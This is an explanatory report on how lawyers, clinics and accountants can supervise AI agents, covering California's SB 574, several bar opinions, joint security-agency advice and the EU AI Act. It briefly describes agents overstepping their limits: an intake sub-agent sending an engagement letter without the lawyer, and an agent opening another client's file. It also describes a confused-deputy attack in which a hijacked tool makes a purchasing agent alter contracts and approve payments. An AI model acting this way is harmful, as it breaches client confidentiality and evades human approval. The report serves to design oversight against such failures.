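Permission limits, approval gates and logs let a lawyer supervise a fast agent at a human pace, without watching it work.

One solution Stephens suggests is an exception that would let lawyers check only an agent's final output. This would make long tasks easier to supervise, but lawyers would miss some of the problems that matter most in a law firm. For example, if an agent opens another client's file while preparing an accurate summary, the summary may not show the breach.

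### A binding law from January 2027

California's legislature acted before the State Bar finished its rules. SB 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI, according to Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*. Lawyers may still use AI to assist them, but they must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors, and they may not file a court document containing citations that nobody has personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that the citation rule covers every citation, including one from a paralegal or an old brief.

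Neither "delegate" nor "practice of law" has a clear meaning here. Before the bill passed, Fraser (2026) wrote in *California SB 574* that the bill's other duties allow for supervision, while this one is an outright ban. In 1922 a California court adopted a definition of legal practice that included preparing contracts and other legal documents. Under that definition, a strict reading of the ban might stop an agent from drafting a settlement agreement, even if a lawyer checked every line.

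Most later readings of the ban are narrower. Holland & Knight thinks AI can help with research, drafting and correspondence as long as lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgement. Farella Braun + Martel, another law firm, expects the ban to do little to deter lawyers from using AI (*SB 574 Advances*, 2026). *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes the law as stopping lawyers from "fully handing over" core legal work. The word "fully" supports the narrower reading, but it doesn't appear in the ban itself.

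The settlement agent should be safe on the narrower reading, because the associate checks its summary against the draft terms before sending it. An agent that wrote legal advice and sent it to a client before a lawyer had read it would be much harder to defend. The law doesn't mention approval gates, but having a lawyer approve legal advice before it goes out is the obvious way to show that a lawyer exercised the judgement.

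The law's ban on entering confidential information into generative AI systems appears to cover only public tools, as Farella Braun + Martel describe it. Carolino summarises the ban without that limit, which would stop an agent from reading a client's file at all. An earlier version of the bill, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), counted a system as public if it let unauthorised people see the data or trained on the data without the lawyer's permission. A firm's contract with its vendor should rule out both.

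### Client intake in Oregon

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) addresses agents that talk to potential clients on a law firm's website. Its answer to whether lawyers may use them is "Yes, qualified."

In the opinion's example, a lawyer gives an agent the goal of turning a person into a client. The agent creates helpers to collect the person's details, draft an engagement letter and update the firm's records. If one of them sends the letter without consulting the lawyer, the person may reasonably believe that the lawyer represents them. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on that reasonable belief, so the lawyer could owe professional duties to a person the lawyer has never heard of.

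The Oregon State Bar considers it prudent to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's autonomous actions. For conversations, it recommends automatically notifying a lawyer so that the lawyer or trained staff can review them promptly. Under this guidance, an agent could hold a conversation before anyone reviewed it, but would need a lawyer's approval to send an engagement letter. This division is sensible because a chatbot that needed approval for every reply would be too slow to be useful.

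An intake agent can also cause a conflict by collecting too much information. Suppose a tenant describes a dispute to the agent, and the firm already acts for the landlord. If the tenant reveals information that could be used against them, the firm may have to stop acting for the landlord in that dispute. The agent should therefore ask who is involved and check for conflicts before it asks what happened. This check protects the same interests as an ethical wall, but it must happen before the firm has a client or a file.

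Oregon and California base the duty to supervise on different rules. Oregon's opinion treats the company that provides the agent as the party the lawyer must supervise, as NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) points out. California's ethics committee treats supervising the agent as part of a lawyer's competence. In both states, the lawyer is responsible for the work.

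NWSidebar's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025) describes Oregon's general opinion on AI as similar to Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in 2024. The ABA is a voluntary national body, and its opinion interprets model rules that each state can adapt. Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task.

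The Florida Bar has proposed an advisory opinion under which agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that needs a lawyer's own judgement, according to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026). That would put negotiation in the "never" tier, even with an approver. The Alabama State Bar's 2026 opinion applies existing duties to agents without creating new ones, according to *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (National Law Review, 2026).

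### What security agencies advise

In May 2026 six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The advice is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and firms do not have to follow it.

Another example of the confused deputy problem involves an agent that handles purchasing. To avoid delays, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at installation. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

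The agencies recommend giving each agent the least access it needs and rechecking its authority at every request. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. High-impact actions and requests to delete logs should always wait for a person's approval. Accountants should find the examples useful, since several involve payments, refunds or billing.

The hardest advice for an office to follow is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Almost everything in a law firm's files is confidential, and so are a clinic's patient records and an accountant's payroll data. Taken literally, the advice would rule out the settlement summary and most other uses that make an agent worth buying. Some professional organisations already use agents, and California's guidance assumes that an agent may have access to client files if the lawyer limits that access.

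The agencies also advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, starting with low-risk tasks, and to keep assessing them. An office could start with public legal research or meeting-room bookings, then allow drafting on one matter once it has tested that the limits work. Drafting on a matter would still depart from the advice on sensitive tasks. A firm that goes ahead should record its decision and the controls it relied on, because a client whose data leaks may well ask why the firm went against the advice of six security agencies.

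### Clinics, accountants and the EU AI Act

California also has a new law protecting the right of doctors and other licensed providers to use their own judgement when AI tools assist with patient care, according to the Governor of California. A clinic's software should therefore let the clinician reject the AI's recommendation. The law offers little guidance on what an agent may read. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard is more useful for that, although it wasn't written for agents.

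For accountants, the bank controls some of the approval steps. EU payment rules require payment providers, not accountancy practices, to show the payer the amount and payee. An agent that starts an online payment may therefore have to wait for a person to complete the bank's approval step, even if the practice has given it permission to pay.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies that make these systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

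Most ordinary office agents fall outside this rule. The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, but not a law firm's tool for summarising a settlement for its client. It also includes software that screens job applicants, so a law firm could be covered if it used an agent to shortlist trainees. Some medical software is high-risk too, but a tool that only books appointments generally isn't.

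The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, so a firm that might be covered should check the date in the current text.

The table shows the legal force of each text and the permission or gate it implies.

| Text | Binding? | Who it covers | Permission or gate |
|---|---|---|---|
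| SB 574 | From 1 January 2027 | Lawyers and arbitrators in California | A lawyer approves legal advice and verifies citations |
| California's guidance | No, but the duties it explains are | Lawyers in California | Limited file access, and review before client information leaves |
| California's proposed rules | Not yet | Lawyers in California | Written procedures for using AI |
| Oregon's opinion | Advisory | Lawyers in Oregon | Approval for an agent's autonomous actions |
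| ABA Opinion 512 | Advisory | Lawyers, through their state's rules | Checks that suit the tool and task |
| Florida's proposed opinion | No, and still a draft | Lawyers in Florida | No negotiating or taking depositions |
| Six-agency guidance | No | Organisations that build or use agents | Least privilege, and approval for high-impact actions |
| HIPAA | Yes | US clinics, hospitals and insurers | Access to the minimum necessary patient data |
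| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, once it applies | Makers of high-risk systems | A way to override or stop the system |

### Can a lawyer review every output?

The State Bar of California holds lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all of an AI system's "outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Whether lawyers can do this depends on what counts as an output. The invented figures below illustrate how quickly the review work grows for one associate with a busy agent.

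| What the associate reviews | Number a day | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client emails | 5 | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| File notes | 40 | 2 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Tool calls, such as searches and opened documents | 400 | 30 seconds | 200 minutes |

Reviewing the emails takes less than half an hour, which is reasonable for legal advice. Adding the file notes brings the total to an hour and 45 minutes, and the agent may no longer save the associate any time. Reviewing every tool call as well would take more than five hours. No firm would do this for long, so permissions have to control most of the individual steps.

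The file notes are the hardest case. Checking one in ten would take only eight minutes a day, but it wouldn't satisfy a literal duty to review everything. Sampling fits better with the June draft's duty to use professional judgement, or with SB 574's "reasonable steps".

Another option is to review each note when somebody needs it. Elsewhere in the guidance, the State Bar refers to outputs "used in providing legal services", and a note that nobody has read arguably hasn't been used that way yet. The firm could mark all the agent's notes as unreviewed and require lawyers to check each one before relying on it. If they use eight of the forty notes, the checks take 16 minutes. As with time entries, other agents should use only notes that a person has reviewed.

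Even an associate with enough time may miss errors, as many of the programmers and doctors in the experiments did. A regulator can require a lawyer to read an email but can't ensure that the lawyer notices the wrong deadline. An automated reviewer might catch some of these errors, but it can't take over a California lawyer's duty, because lawyers there may not delegate their professional judgement to AI.

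SB 574's rule on citations is easier to follow because it specifies what lawyers must check. Holland & Knight suggests confirming that each case exists, is still good law and supports the point. At ten minutes per citation, checking a brief with 19 citations would take a little over three hours, and a careful lawyer would do most of that work anyway. Regulators could be equally specific about agents. An instruction to compare every date and amount in a client email with the source document would be more useful to an associate than a duty to review all outputs. A firm can add that instruction to its own policy now.
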